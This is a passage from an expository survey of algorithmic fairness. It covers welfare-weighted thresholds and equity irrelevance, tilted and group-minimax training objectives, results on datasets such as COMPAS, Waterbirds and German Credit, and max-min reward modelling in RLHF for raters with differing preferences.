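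| Weight on the second group | Applicants admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.14 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Between 1.14 and 1.8 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Above 1.8 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.2 |

The college uses the same four predictions in every row. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the planner's best policy is always to admit applicants above their group's cut-off, which is lower for the group with the higher weight. At a weight of 1.2, for example, the college could use cut-offs of 0.82 and about 0.68. They call the result *equity irrelevance*, because the planner's preference for equity changes the cut-offs but not the predictor.

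The weight multiplies the outcome, so it does not help an applicant who is certain to fail. The scores that Rolf and colleagues derive from demographic parity instead add a fixed amount for each approval. The weight also does not favour the worst-off individual. The applicant with a 50% chance of graduating gets a place only when the weight exceeds 1.8, and always after the stronger applicant from the same group.

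### Why the weights leave the predictor unchanged

To apply her weights, the planner needs an estimate of θ for each applicant, and her best estimate does not depend on how much she values that applicant's success. Restricting the predictor during training removes information that she could otherwise choose to use or ignore. With an accurate predictor, she can therefore make any selection she could make with a restricted one.

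Suppose the college removes test scores from the predictor because the second group has lower scores on average. If scores were the only difference between that group's two applicants, the predictor now gives both of them 0.6. At a weight of 1.2, each counts for 0.72, so the college goes back to admitting the two applicants from the first group, and the stronger applicant in the second group loses a place. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a firm records where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there. The firm then cannot identify the students who excelled at under-resourced schools, many of whom may belong to minorities.

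The tilted objective can do comparable damage. Suppose a lender can distinguish two types of loan applicant. Among every four applicants of the first type, three bring in nothing and one brings in 10. Every applicant of the second type brings in 4. The averages are 2.5 and 4, so the lender should prefer the second type. With squared error, minimising the tilted objective moves the prediction for the first type towards 5 as λ grows, and leaves the prediction for the second type at 4. Once λ is above about 0.035, the lender ranks the wrong type first. This doesn't make the lending fairer, because the error comes from outliers within a type and is unrelated to who is disadvantaged.

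Biased records do not change the conclusion in the model. Suppose an employer wants to predict productivity but has only performance reviews, and believes that managers underrate the second group by 0.1. It should train on the reviews as they are and add 0.1 to that group's predictions afterwards. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should ignore the records only if she believes they carry no information about the true outcome. With enough data, predicting the reviews accurately and then correcting the predictions is as good as any other procedure. But the 0.1 has to come from the employer's beliefs, because the employer cannot estimate it from the reviews alone, and more data will not correct a mistaken belief.

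An algorithm trained on records of biased decisions can favour the group those decisions harmed. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of judges who release Black defendants only if they are especially likely to return to court. The released Black defendants are then lower-risk than the released white defendants, and an algorithm trained on the records of both groups learns this. The effect depends on the judges having information that the algorithm lacks, and on the records covering only people they released. An algorithm trained to predict the judges' decisions, rather than whether defendants return to court, would copy the judges' bias.

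Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues support the argument in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) with data on college admissions. They find that including variables such as race in the predictor can increase both equity and efficiency. One way it can do this is by improving the rankings within each group. If school grades predict graduation better than test scores in one group, and the reverse holds in the other, a predictor that leaves out group membership has to compromise between them. Including group membership removes the need to compromise, so the college can pick stronger students from both groups. It can then produce more graduates with the same share of disadvantaged students, or use some of the gain to admit more of them. This is good evidence against excluding race from a predictor, but weaker evidence against the tilted objective, which doesn't require excluding any variable.

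### The economists' case against constraints

Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that regulators should prefer an economic approach, with equity irrelevance at its core, to fairness constraints. In one of his examples, a health system has limited places in a diabetes prevention programme. He would let the algorithm use all available data, including demographic data, to estimate each patient's risk, and the health system would then set a risk threshold for each group. The health system would have to defend those thresholds openly, whereas a constraint can hide the same value judgements inside a technical procedure.

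Gans relies on Rambachan and colleagues' division of the average gap between two groups' predictions into three parts: a real difference in outcomes, errors in how the data record those outcomes, and errors in estimation. Better data and training can shrink both kinds of error. A real difference, such as one in diabetes rates, will remain until its causes change. He objects that fairness constraints try to remove the whole gap. That is true of demographic parity but not of equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

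His practical claims go further than his evidence. He reports that unconstrained predictors with group-specific thresholds consistently do better in lending, hiring and health care, but cites no studies. His account of what randomised trials of the two approaches would show is a prediction. Rambachan and colleagues are more cautious about the theory than he is, and describe the equity irrelevance results as "limited by their assumptions".

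### Thresholds on every efficient policy

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, reach a related conclusion without assuming a particular welfare function. They study yes-or-no decisions that depend on an uncertain yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The decision-maker and the people affected each have their own values for the possible results. For the people affected, a drug with severe side effects benefits patients who have the disease and harms those who do not. Wilms and Heitz average these benefits and harms within each group. They can then compare groups by the gap between their averages, the level of the worst-off group, or a score that gives extra weight to disadvantaged groups.

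They then find that, for all these measures, the decision rules on the Pareto frontier between the decision-maker's goals and fairness are group-specific thresholds on the probability of success. This is roughly because the lender's expected profit from a loan and the borrower's expected benefit are both linear in the chance of repayment. Any fixed trade-off between the two is also linear and crosses zero at most once, so the lender approves everyone in the group on one side of some cut-off.

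The frontier is the same whether a designer alters the data, the training or the final decisions, and finding it requires only the distribution of success probabilities in each group. Building fairness into training therefore cannot beat applying well-chosen thresholds to accurate predictions. Some training-time methods may also reach the frontier, so the result does not show that they are worse.

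Some of these thresholds are upper limits, so the decision-maker prefers people who are less likely to succeed. Suppose a rule requires the same expected repayment rate among approved borrowers in two groups. One group has two applicants, with repayment chances of 0.95 and 0.85, and the other has one, with a chance of 0.85. A lender that wants to lend to both groups has to turn down its best applicant. Earlier work found upper limits for this criterion, and Wilms and Heitz show that they can also arise when a fairness measure accounts for how decisions affect people.

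This can't happen under the welfare function of Rambachan and colleagues. If the weights are positive, an applicant who is more likely to succeed always counts for more than a less likely one in the same group. A designer who wants thresholds but thinks it absurd to reject the best applicant therefore has a reason to use welfare weights instead of a measure of equality between groups.

### When fairness has to enter training

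The proof of equity irrelevance allows a separate estimate for every combination of group and characteristics, so improving one estimate never makes another worse. In real models, it often does. For example, a logistic regression may include group membership but still assume that each additional year of education has the same effect in both groups.

Suppose a clinic can ask patients only one screening question. The first question identifies the right patients 90% of the time in the larger group and 60% of the time in the smaller one. The second is right 80% of the time in both. If the larger group makes up 90% of patients, the first question is more accurate overall, at 87% against 80%. But a planner who counts errors in the smaller group more than 4.5 times as heavily as errors in the larger one should choose the second. If the clinic asks the first question, changing the threshold later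 can't recover the answers to the second. The planner's weights therefore have to influence which question the clinic asks, and so which model it trains.

The lender's choice among models A, B and C has the same structure, since a short list forces the lender to trade one person's loss against another's. Liang and colleagues show that a freer choice can remove the conflict between groups, because a designer who can use group membership and any algorithm can give both groups their lowest possible errors at once. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a statistical test of whether an algorithm could become fairer without losing accuracy or profit. The test works under any fixed restriction on the type of algorithm, so a designer can use it to check whether her simple model could easily be improved.

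Large, flexible models weaken this objection to equity irrelevance but do not remove it. A small group may have too few records for a model to learn its patterns separately, and then the model relies partly on patterns from everyone else. The theorem also assumes the set of records is fixed. A planner who puts more weight on the smaller group has more reason to pay for additional records about it, so her values can affect the predictor before training begins.

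Sometimes the prediction error is itself the harm. Suppose a pump automatically sets one drug dose for four patients with identical records. Three need no drug and one needs 10 units, and the harm to each patient is the square of the error. The most accurate dose is 2.5, which gives an average harm of 18.75 and a maximum of 56.25. A dose of 5 gives every patient a harm of 25, so the average is higher but the maximum is lower. A designer who cares enough about the worst-off patient will prefer 5. Because the pump acts directly on the prediction, she can't apply this preference in a later step. The tilted objective does what she wants here, though the same shift towards 5 misled the lender.

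Group weights would not change the pump's doses if it could set a separate dose for each group, because the most accurate dose for one group would not affect the other. The conflict arises because the designer cares about individuals who look the same in the records. An economist could reply that the predictor should output the whole distribution, a three-in-four chance of needing nothing and a one-in-four chance of needing 10, and that the designer should use it to choose the dose. This would separate prediction from decision again, provided that the data are good enough to estimate rare needs as well as averages.

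The argument also requires permission to use group membership. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) notes that the US Supreme Court effectively abolished affirmative action in college admissions in June 2023. A college with a single cut-off admits the applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, whatever weight it puts on the second group. To admit the applicant with 0.7, it would have to change the scores, perhaps by giving more credit for characteristics that are common in the second group. Training can have this effect unintentionally. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, a training-time method produces group-specific thresholds without access to group membership. Gans argues that the economic approach fits anti-discrimination law better than constraints do, because the law focuses on unequal treatment. This is hard to accept, since a separate threshold for each group is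 plainly unequal treatment.

### When private firms build the algorithm

In many settings the planner neither trains the predictor nor selects the applicants. Rambachan and colleagues therefore also study a regulator who oversees many employers, some of whom are prejudiced and undervalue the output of disadvantaged workers. The regulator cannot tell which employers are prejudiced, and her only tool is to ban employers from using particular characteristics in their decisions. She wants employers to hire the most productive workers and has no further preference for equity.

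Suppose the regulator bans the use of group membership. An employer who values disadvantaged workers' output at 80% compares two applicants. The first has a predicted output of 0.7 and lives in a neighbourhood where 90% of applicants are disadvantaged. The second has a predicted output of 0.6 and lives where 10% are. The employer values the first at 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.574 and the second at 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.588, so it hires the applicant with the lower predicted output. Banning the use of neighbourhood as well would prevent this. But if neighbourhood helps to predict output, that ban also makes unprejudiced employers less accurate, and without algorithms the regulator doesn't know whether neighbourhood helps. Rambachan and colleagues call this the *flexibility trade-off*. They prove that if prejudice is strong enough to change how employers rank applicants, some discrimination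 always remains.

Algorithms help if employers have to disclose the training data, the training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The regulator can then find out which characteristics predict output. Her best policy is to let employers use those characteristics in decisions but ban the use of group membership, which eliminates discrimination in the model. If employers disclose only the decision rule, nothing improves. The regulator can see that an employer uses neighbourhood, but cannot tell whether the employer uses it because it predicts output or because of prejudice.

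This policy differs from the one Gans recommends. The planner who made her own decisions used group membership to set separate cut-offs, whereas the regulator forbids employers to do so. The regulator can do this because the model assumes that group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the relevant characteristics are known, and that she only wants to end prejudice. A regulator who put a weight of 1.2 on disadvantaged workers would need a different policy, which the paper does not derive.

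The result also depends on the assumption that characteristics associated with higher output are less common in the disadvantaged group. Suppose instead that speaking a second language raises predicted output from 0.6 to 0.7, and that 90% of applicants who speak one are disadvantaged, compared with 10% of those who don't. The regulator allows employers to consider languages because they predict output. The prejudiced employer then makes the same calculation as before and turns away the better worker. In the model, the regulator can only ban characteristics. In practice, a regulator who could see every prediction might instead require employers to hire applicants with the highest predicted output first.

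"No discrimination" also has a narrow meaning here. It means only that prejudiced employers make the same decisions as unprejudiced ones with the same predictor and the same number of jobs. Large gaps in hiring between the groups can remain. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) criticises definitions of this type because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit and so reflect the interests of decision-makers more than those of disadvantaged groups. The criticism applies to this part of the model, but not to the part where the planner sets her own welfare weights.

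A real audit would also have to catch manipulation. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that a firm could deliberately train a poor predictor that happens to favour one group. An auditor could check for this by training her own predictor on the same data and seeing whether it was much more accurate. Other tricks are harder to detect this way. A firm could build a training set that gives minority workers a bad track record, and an auditor who trained on the same set would reproduce the bias. It could also choose to predict an outcome that puts one group at a disadvantage. A data-entry firm that measured hours at work instead of the amount of data entered might disadvantage women, who may work different hours because of responsibilities at home.

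Rambachan and colleagues assume throughout that the firm and society agree on the outcome. Both of their papers describe a case where they may not have agreed, an American health-care algorithm meant to direct the sickest patients to extra help. It predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health, which produced large racial disparities in enrolment. Cost may have been a careless stand-in for health, or it may have been what hospitals and insurers cared about. Either way, the algorithm could have passed an audit that checked only whether it predicted cost accurately. To correct the disparity at its source, a regulator would have to change what the algorithm predicts, and therefore its training objective.

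## Experiments on prediction datasets

Rigobon tested the tilted objective on five public datasets. On each, he trained a series of logistic regressions, simple models that turn a weighted sum of recorded facts into a probability, increasing λ with each model. He then plotted each model's average and maximum loss, both for individuals and for groups.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Effect of raising λ on individual losses |
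|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race | Maximum falls, average rises |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime in a US county | Poverty quartile | Maximum falls, average rises |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Race | Maximum barely improves |
| Bank Marketing | Whether a customer accepts an offer | Marital status | Maximum barely improves |
| Credit Card Default | Whether a cardholder defaults | Marital status | Almost none |

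The last three rows do not justify ignoring the conflict between the two goods. A logistic regression can always predict a probability of one-half for everybody, which gives everyone a loss of 0.25 under squared error. A model trained on average loss will usually predict a default probability below 10% for a few people who do default, giving them a loss above 0.81. A designer could therefore lower the maximum loss on these datasets too, by making the model useless. The values of λ that Rigobon tried were probably too low to have this effect.

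The same drift towards one-half may explain an odd result on COMPAS. As λ increased, the losses of the racial groups became more equal, but the average and the highest group loss both rose. The tilted objective never selects a model that is worse for every person, but it can select one that is worse on average for every group, because it lowers the losses of a few badly predicted individuals while raising the losses of everyone else in their groups.

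Rigobon then replaced logistic regression with neural networks of one to four layers. On COMPAS, the extra layers hardly changed the average loss but greatly reduced the maximum loss. At an average loss of 0.2, for example, the larger networks had a much lower maximum loss. He suggests that making a model more complex may increase Rawlsian good more than utilitarian good. The model that was most equal across the groups was often not the one with the lowest loss for the worst-off group.

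Memorisation could also explain the lower maximum loss in deeper networks. Rigobon measured every loss on the same people he used to train the networks, which were small and date from 2023. A network with more layers can lower its maximum loss by memorising the few people it would otherwise get most wrong, without improving its predictions for new applicants.

### Worst-group performance on new data

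Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, had already found this problem in much larger networks. They minimised the highest average loss of any group. This is a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model for the worst of several possible populations. Here the possible populations are all mixtures of the groups, and the worst mixture is always a single group.

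The groups in these datasets combine the correct answer with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. Its smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

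The table gives accuracy on new data for the group that each model serves worst.

| Dataset | Average loss, standard training | Worst-group loss, standard training | Worst-group loss, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the new objective made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, including those in the smallest group. Once every training loss is close to zero, so are the average and the maximum, and further training can barely improve either objective. The same would be true of the tilted objective at any λ, since L always lies between the average and the maximum.

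The gains appeared when Sagawa and colleagues added strong *regularisation*, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They used early stopping, which ends training sooner, and a penalty on large weights, set at up to 10,000 times its usual strength. The penalty worked on both image datasets but not on MultiNLI.

The improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 6.7% under ordinary training to 86.0% at the same early-stopping settings, overstates the benefit, because early stopping badly hurts the worst group under ordinary training. Compared with the ordinary model that has the best worst-group accuracy on each dataset, the gains are about 26, 47 and 12 percentage points, and average accuracy is about 4, 3 and 1 points lower. These gains are large relative to the loss in average accuracy. But the networks are old, and misclassifying a waterbird on land is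 at best analogous to treating a person badly.

Regularisation did not remove the disadvantage of small groups. In one of the Waterbirds models with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding a term to each group's training loss, inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so that training gives more weight to groups whose accuracy is likely to drop more on new data.

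Diana and colleagues prove a bound of a similar shape. With high probability, the gap between a group's error in the training records and its error among new people is at most a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)+d\log n_k}{n_k}}$$

where n_k is the number of records from group k, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The smallest group therefore limits how well anyone can know the highest group error. A single person is a group of one, for which the bound is so loose that it guarantees nothing. This is a strong statistical reason to protect groups instead of individuals, whatever the moral case for individuals.

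### Group minimax on medical, income and credit data

Diana and colleagues train their minimax model as a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains an ordinary model on weighted data, and the regulator then multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's error. The weights resemble those of the tilted objective, except that they build up over many rounds. The final model randomizes over the models from all the rounds. With eight groups, 104 rounds are enough to guarantee that the highest group error is within 0.1 of the best possible. The version with a ceiling on group error needs about 336,000 rounds for its guarantee. Both numbers are worst cases, so actual training may need far fewer rounds, but each round requires training a model from scratch.

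In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) use a similar method but consider only models on the Pareto frontier for the groups. They predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise average loss | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
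| Sample all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimise the highest group loss | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| The same, then equalise accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Minimising the highest group loss (minimax) nearly quadrupled accuracy for the worst group, but equal sampling, a much simpler method, achieved about nine-tenths of that gain. Compared with equal sampling, minimax added 5.8 points for the worst group and lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points, and this is the trade-off a designer would have to consider. Equalising accuracy (last row) reduced the gap by another 5.7 points without helping the worst group, which is a mild case of levelling down.

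These numbers require careful interpretation because the groups are defined partly by whether the patient died. A model can reach 89.5% accuracy by predicting survival for almost everyone, but it is then wrong about most patients who die. Much of the improvement probably comes from predicting death more often. Whether that is fairer depends on how the hospital uses the predictions and how bad a false alarm is compared with failing to predict a death.

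On the Adult income data there was very little to gain. The ordinary logistic regression was right for 80.5% of men and 92.3% of women, and the minimax network for 81.3% of men and 92.1% of women. Martinez and colleagues offer a theory of when this happens. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, a group's loss is the sum of noise that no model could remove and the extra loss from sharing a model with groups that need different predictions. The extra loss disappears if the recorded facts predict the outcome in the same way for everyone or, as Liang and colleagues also found, if they reveal which group a person belongs to. The groups may still have unequal losses, but moving weight from one to another cannot lower any group's loss.

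*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* also applies the tilted objective to groups, in an experiment on the Taiwanese credit-card data that Rigobon later used. The task was to compress each record into a few numbers while losing as little information as possible. Ordinary compression did not work equally well for cardholders with more education and those with less. A tilt of 10 narrowed the gap, while a tilt of 200 made the two groups' losses almost identical and matched the minimax solution. A group's loss was how much worse it did than with its own best compression, so the worst-off group is the one that loses most by sharing a model, which need not be the group with the worst results.

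### When nobody has recorded the groups

All these methods require group labels for the training data. A company that runs a speech recogniser or a keyboard app often has none. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, protect every group above some minimum size without knowing who is in it. They minimise

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)^2}+\eta$$

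A person whose loss is below the threshold η adds nothing to the sum, and a person whose loss is above it adds the square of the excess. C grows as the minimum group size shrinks. Training chooses the η that gives the lowest value, and the result is an upper bound on the average loss of any group of at least the minimum size.

Their main worry is that minimizing average loss can make a small disparity grow. People whom a product serves badly tend to leave, so the next version learns from fewer people like them and serves the remaining ones even worse. In a simulation, two groups started out equal in size and accuracy. Under average loss, random fluctuations gave one group slightly fewer users, training then favoured the other, and in most runs the shrinking group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining. Under the robust objective, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.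 A fixed list of models like the lender's cannot capture this effect because the choice of model does not change who applies next.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 online workers. They trained the systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions, and asked each worker to type tweets from one of the two dialects. They used the workers' ratings to simulate how the user base would change over time. With the robust objective, median satisfaction among users typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for users typing Standard American English.

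The minority group ended up more satisfied than the majority, which nobody had intended. The workers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words. The training loss was therefore a poor measure of how much an error mattered to them, and designers who treat loss as a measure of harm should expect similar surprises. The workers were typing tweets assigned to them, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who speak each dialect.

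Because it works without labels, the method can also focus on people who have the highest losses but don't belong to any group that has suffered discrimination. It may focus mostly on a group that does well on average but has a few members with very high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions.

### Outliers and mislabelled records

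Any objective that emphasises high losses also emphasises mistakes in the data. Suppose a single prediction must serve 1,000 people whose true outcomes are all 0, but a typing error has recorded one of them as 10. With squared error as the loss, the prediction depends heavily on the objective.

| Objective | Prediction | Recorded loss of the person at 10 | Loss of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
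| Average loss | 0.01 | 99.8 | 0.0001 |
| Tilted objective, λ = 0.1 | 2.18 | 61.1 | 4.8 |
| Maximum loss | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 0.1 | 98.0 | 0.01 |
| Worse of two groups of 500 | 0.02 | 99.6 | 0.0004 |
| Tilted objective, λ = −2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under maximum loss, one bad record in a thousand moves the prediction halfway to the erroneous value, and one in a million would do the same. Even with a λ of 0.1, the bad record moves the prediction by more than 2. Averaging over the worst 10% or over groups nearly eliminates this effect, because the bad record is averaged with 99 or 499 correct ones.

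Suppose instead that the record is right and one person does have an outcome of 10. The remedies can then leave the worst-off person unprotected. Using groups protects her only if many people in her group are also badly off. Averaging over the worst tenth protects her only to the extent that her interests match those of the other 99 people in it. Anyone choosing between these objectives has to judge how many of the high losses in the data belong to real people with unusual needs, which can't be determined from the losses alone.

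A negative tilt (λ) gives the least weight to the highest losses, which is the opposite of what a fairness objective does. It works well against random errors in the training data. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* tested this on drug-discovery data by replacing 80% of the training outcomes with random numbers. A tilt of −2 reduced the typical error on clean data from 4.74 to 1.68, compared with 1.04 for a model trained only on the correct records. A negative tilt is less reliable when most of the errors follow a pattern, because the model may learn the pattern.

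The same paper combines the two directions, with a positive tilt across groups and a negative tilt across the people within each group. The test used an HIV-1 dataset with one example of the rare class for every 20 of the common one. The table shows accuracy on the rare class before and after 30% of the labels were randomly shuffled.

| Objective | Correct labels | 30% shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50.3% | 24.0% |
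| Worst case over nearby distributions | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Positive tilt on classes, negative on examples | 83.6% | 77.8% |

The worst-case objective did better than average loss with correct labels but far worse with shuffled ones, presumably because it focused on fitting the wrong labels. The two-level version still did well with shuffled labels. However, it ignores people whom the model fits badly within their own group, and these may include the people Rigobon most wants to protect. It also requires choosing two tilts. The positive tilt was 50 here but only 0.1 when the rare class was less rare, so a designer can't reuse a value from one dataset on another.

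Rigobon also expects estimates to vary more from sample to sample as λ grows, even when every record is correct, though he has no proof. The simple case of estimating the centre of a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 supports him. With 100 observations, the sample mean is typically off by about 0.1, while the midpoint between the lowest and highest observations, which minimises the maximum loss, is off by about 0.3. With 10,000 observations, the mean is off by 0.01 and the midpoint is still off by about 0.2.

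But the result depends on the shape of the distribution. If outcomes are spread evenly between two fixed limits, the midpoint is the more accurate of the two. So Rigobon's expectation can't hold for all data, and a proof would need some assumption about how common extreme cases are.

If the loss has no upper limit, L can keep growing as the sample grows, which is a worse problem than noise. This happens for any λ of 0.5 or more when the loss is squared error and prediction errors are normal with a variance of 1, because the population average of e^{λℓ} is then infinite. Bounded losses, such as squared errors in predicted probabilities, avoid this.

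Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove guarantees for unbounded losses, but only when λ is negative. Then e^{λℓ} lies between 0 and 1, so no single person can dominate the average. If the average squared loss is finite and λ approaches zero at the right rate, the gap between the tilted loss in a sample and the average loss in the population shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The paper also covers training data with outliers. These guarantees don't help a designer who wants to protect the worst-off when losses are unbounded, because the proof relies on giving the worst-off less weight.

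### From predictions to utilities on German credit data

Most of these experiments measure a person's loss as prediction error. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) instead measure what a lending decision is worth to the lender and to the applicant. They first train an ordinary classifier, then search for good rules for turning its scores into decisions. They therefore account for fairness when choosing the decision rule rather than when training the classifier, as Rambachan and colleagues recommend.

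One of the datasets is German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applications, and the groups are men and women. The lender earns interest on repaid loans and loses money on defaults. An applicant gains 10 from a loan she repays and loses 5 from one she defaults on. If she is refused, she loses 1 if she would have repaid and nothing if she would have defaulted.

Gupta and colleagues found the rules with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity for men and women, then measured them in utilities. The rules covered only a small range of outcomes, and many were worse than rules chosen directly for their utilities. Optimising a parity criterion on predictions was therefore a poor way to find policies that were good for the people involved.

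They then compared two aims, using a separate rule for each group. Raising the average utility of the worse-off group as far as possible let the lender keep about 98% of its maximum utility, while closing the gap between the groups completely left it with less than 75%. Both cases used the same data and predictions, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of fairness goal. This is good evidence that the equality and worst-off goals in the table of fairness goals can reduce the decision-maker's utility by very different amounts.

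The 98% figure depends heavily on the assumed utilities, though. Under them, an applicant benefits from a loan whenever her chance of repaying is above about 31%. The lender loses only 1% of the loan on a default, so at 5% interest on a two-year loan, it would profit from anyone whose chance of repaying is above about 9%. The lender and applicants therefore agree about nearly everyone, and helping the worse-off group costs the lender little because it mostly means approving loans the lender wants to make anyway. Under Rolf and colleagues' assumptions about profit and default, the lender's cut-off would be 80%, so they would disagree far more often and a Rawlsian aim could be much more expensive.

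Gupta and colleagues reply that the exact constants matter less than how lopsided the lender's gains and losses are and whether the lender and the applicants want the same decisions. But both depend on the constants, so a designer still has to get the constants roughly right.

The experiments also covered lotteries, in which the chance of approval rises smoothly with the score instead of jumping from zero to one at a cut-off. On new data from German Credit, lotteries widened the choice of trade-offs between the lender's utility and equality. The outcomes covered by the group-specific rules rose from 63% to 96% of the range between the worst and best results. Lotteries made little difference for the Rawlsian aim, where coverage was 98% without them and 97% with them. In theory, they help with that aim only if the lender's gains and losses are lopsided and its interests conflict with those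 of at least one group.

The classifier behind these results is weak. It correctly classified 98% of the applicants it had trained on but only 72% of new ones, and a lender that approved everyone would be correct for about 70%. Better predictions could change how much must be given up both to make the groups equal and to help the worse-off group.

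## Experiments on language models trained for people who disagree

A chatbot's advice usually has no outcome to check it against, unlike a loan, which the borrower either repays or doesn't. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. Because people disagree, a fair objective has to account for groups that want different things from the same model.

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score r, to the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

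$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the language model to maximize the score of its answers minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty.

### One reward for everyone

Developers usually fit a single reward model to all the ratings. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with enough data, this model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. Suppose 80% of ratings come from a group that prefers A to B 65% of the time, and 20% from a group that prefers A only 5% of the time. The pooled probability of preferring A is 53%, so the model gives A the higher score.

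This is utilitarian in that every rating counts equally, but it averages votes rather than benefits. If differences in score measure how much people care, A is better than B by 0.62 for the first group and worse by 2.94 for the second. Weighted by group size, the total is −0.09, so a utilitarian who added up the scores would choose B.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how badly a reward model trained on pooled ratings can serve a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes.

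| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the harm to the minority occurs by the time the majority supplies twice as many ratings, when the reward model already predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. The minority supplies a third of the ratings but has much less than a third of the influence, because the majority determines which answer scores higher wherever the two groups have opposing preferences of about equal strength.

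They also prove that a language model trained on the pooled reward falls short of what a group could get from a model of its own. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the ratings falls. They call this an impossibility result, but it isn't specific to pooling, because no single model can be ideal for two groups whose ideal models differ. That includes a model trained to help the worst-off group.

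### Maximising the lowest reward

Their alternative is to fit a separate reward r_u for each group u and maximise the lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the language model, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward and updates the language model to raise the lowest one. It is a language-model version of the group minimax methods that researchers had tried on prediction datasets.

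The first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences didn't conflict.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the worse-served group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

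| Preferences | Pooled reward, 10:1 | Pooled reward, 1:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45.1% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Second pair | 46.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Third pair | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Max-min scores 9 to 12 points higher than the 10:1 column. But the max-min models apparently learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and max-min beats it by about 6, 1 and 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences this small could be chance. Equal sampling alone achieved between half and nine-tenths of the improvement, much as it did in the intensive-care data of Martinez and colleagues.

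### When the minority has few ratings

When each group has a separate reward model, a small group's model has few ratings to learn from. Max-min training then optimizes for a poor estimate of what the minority wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment and found that the minority's score fell as its share of the ratings shrank.

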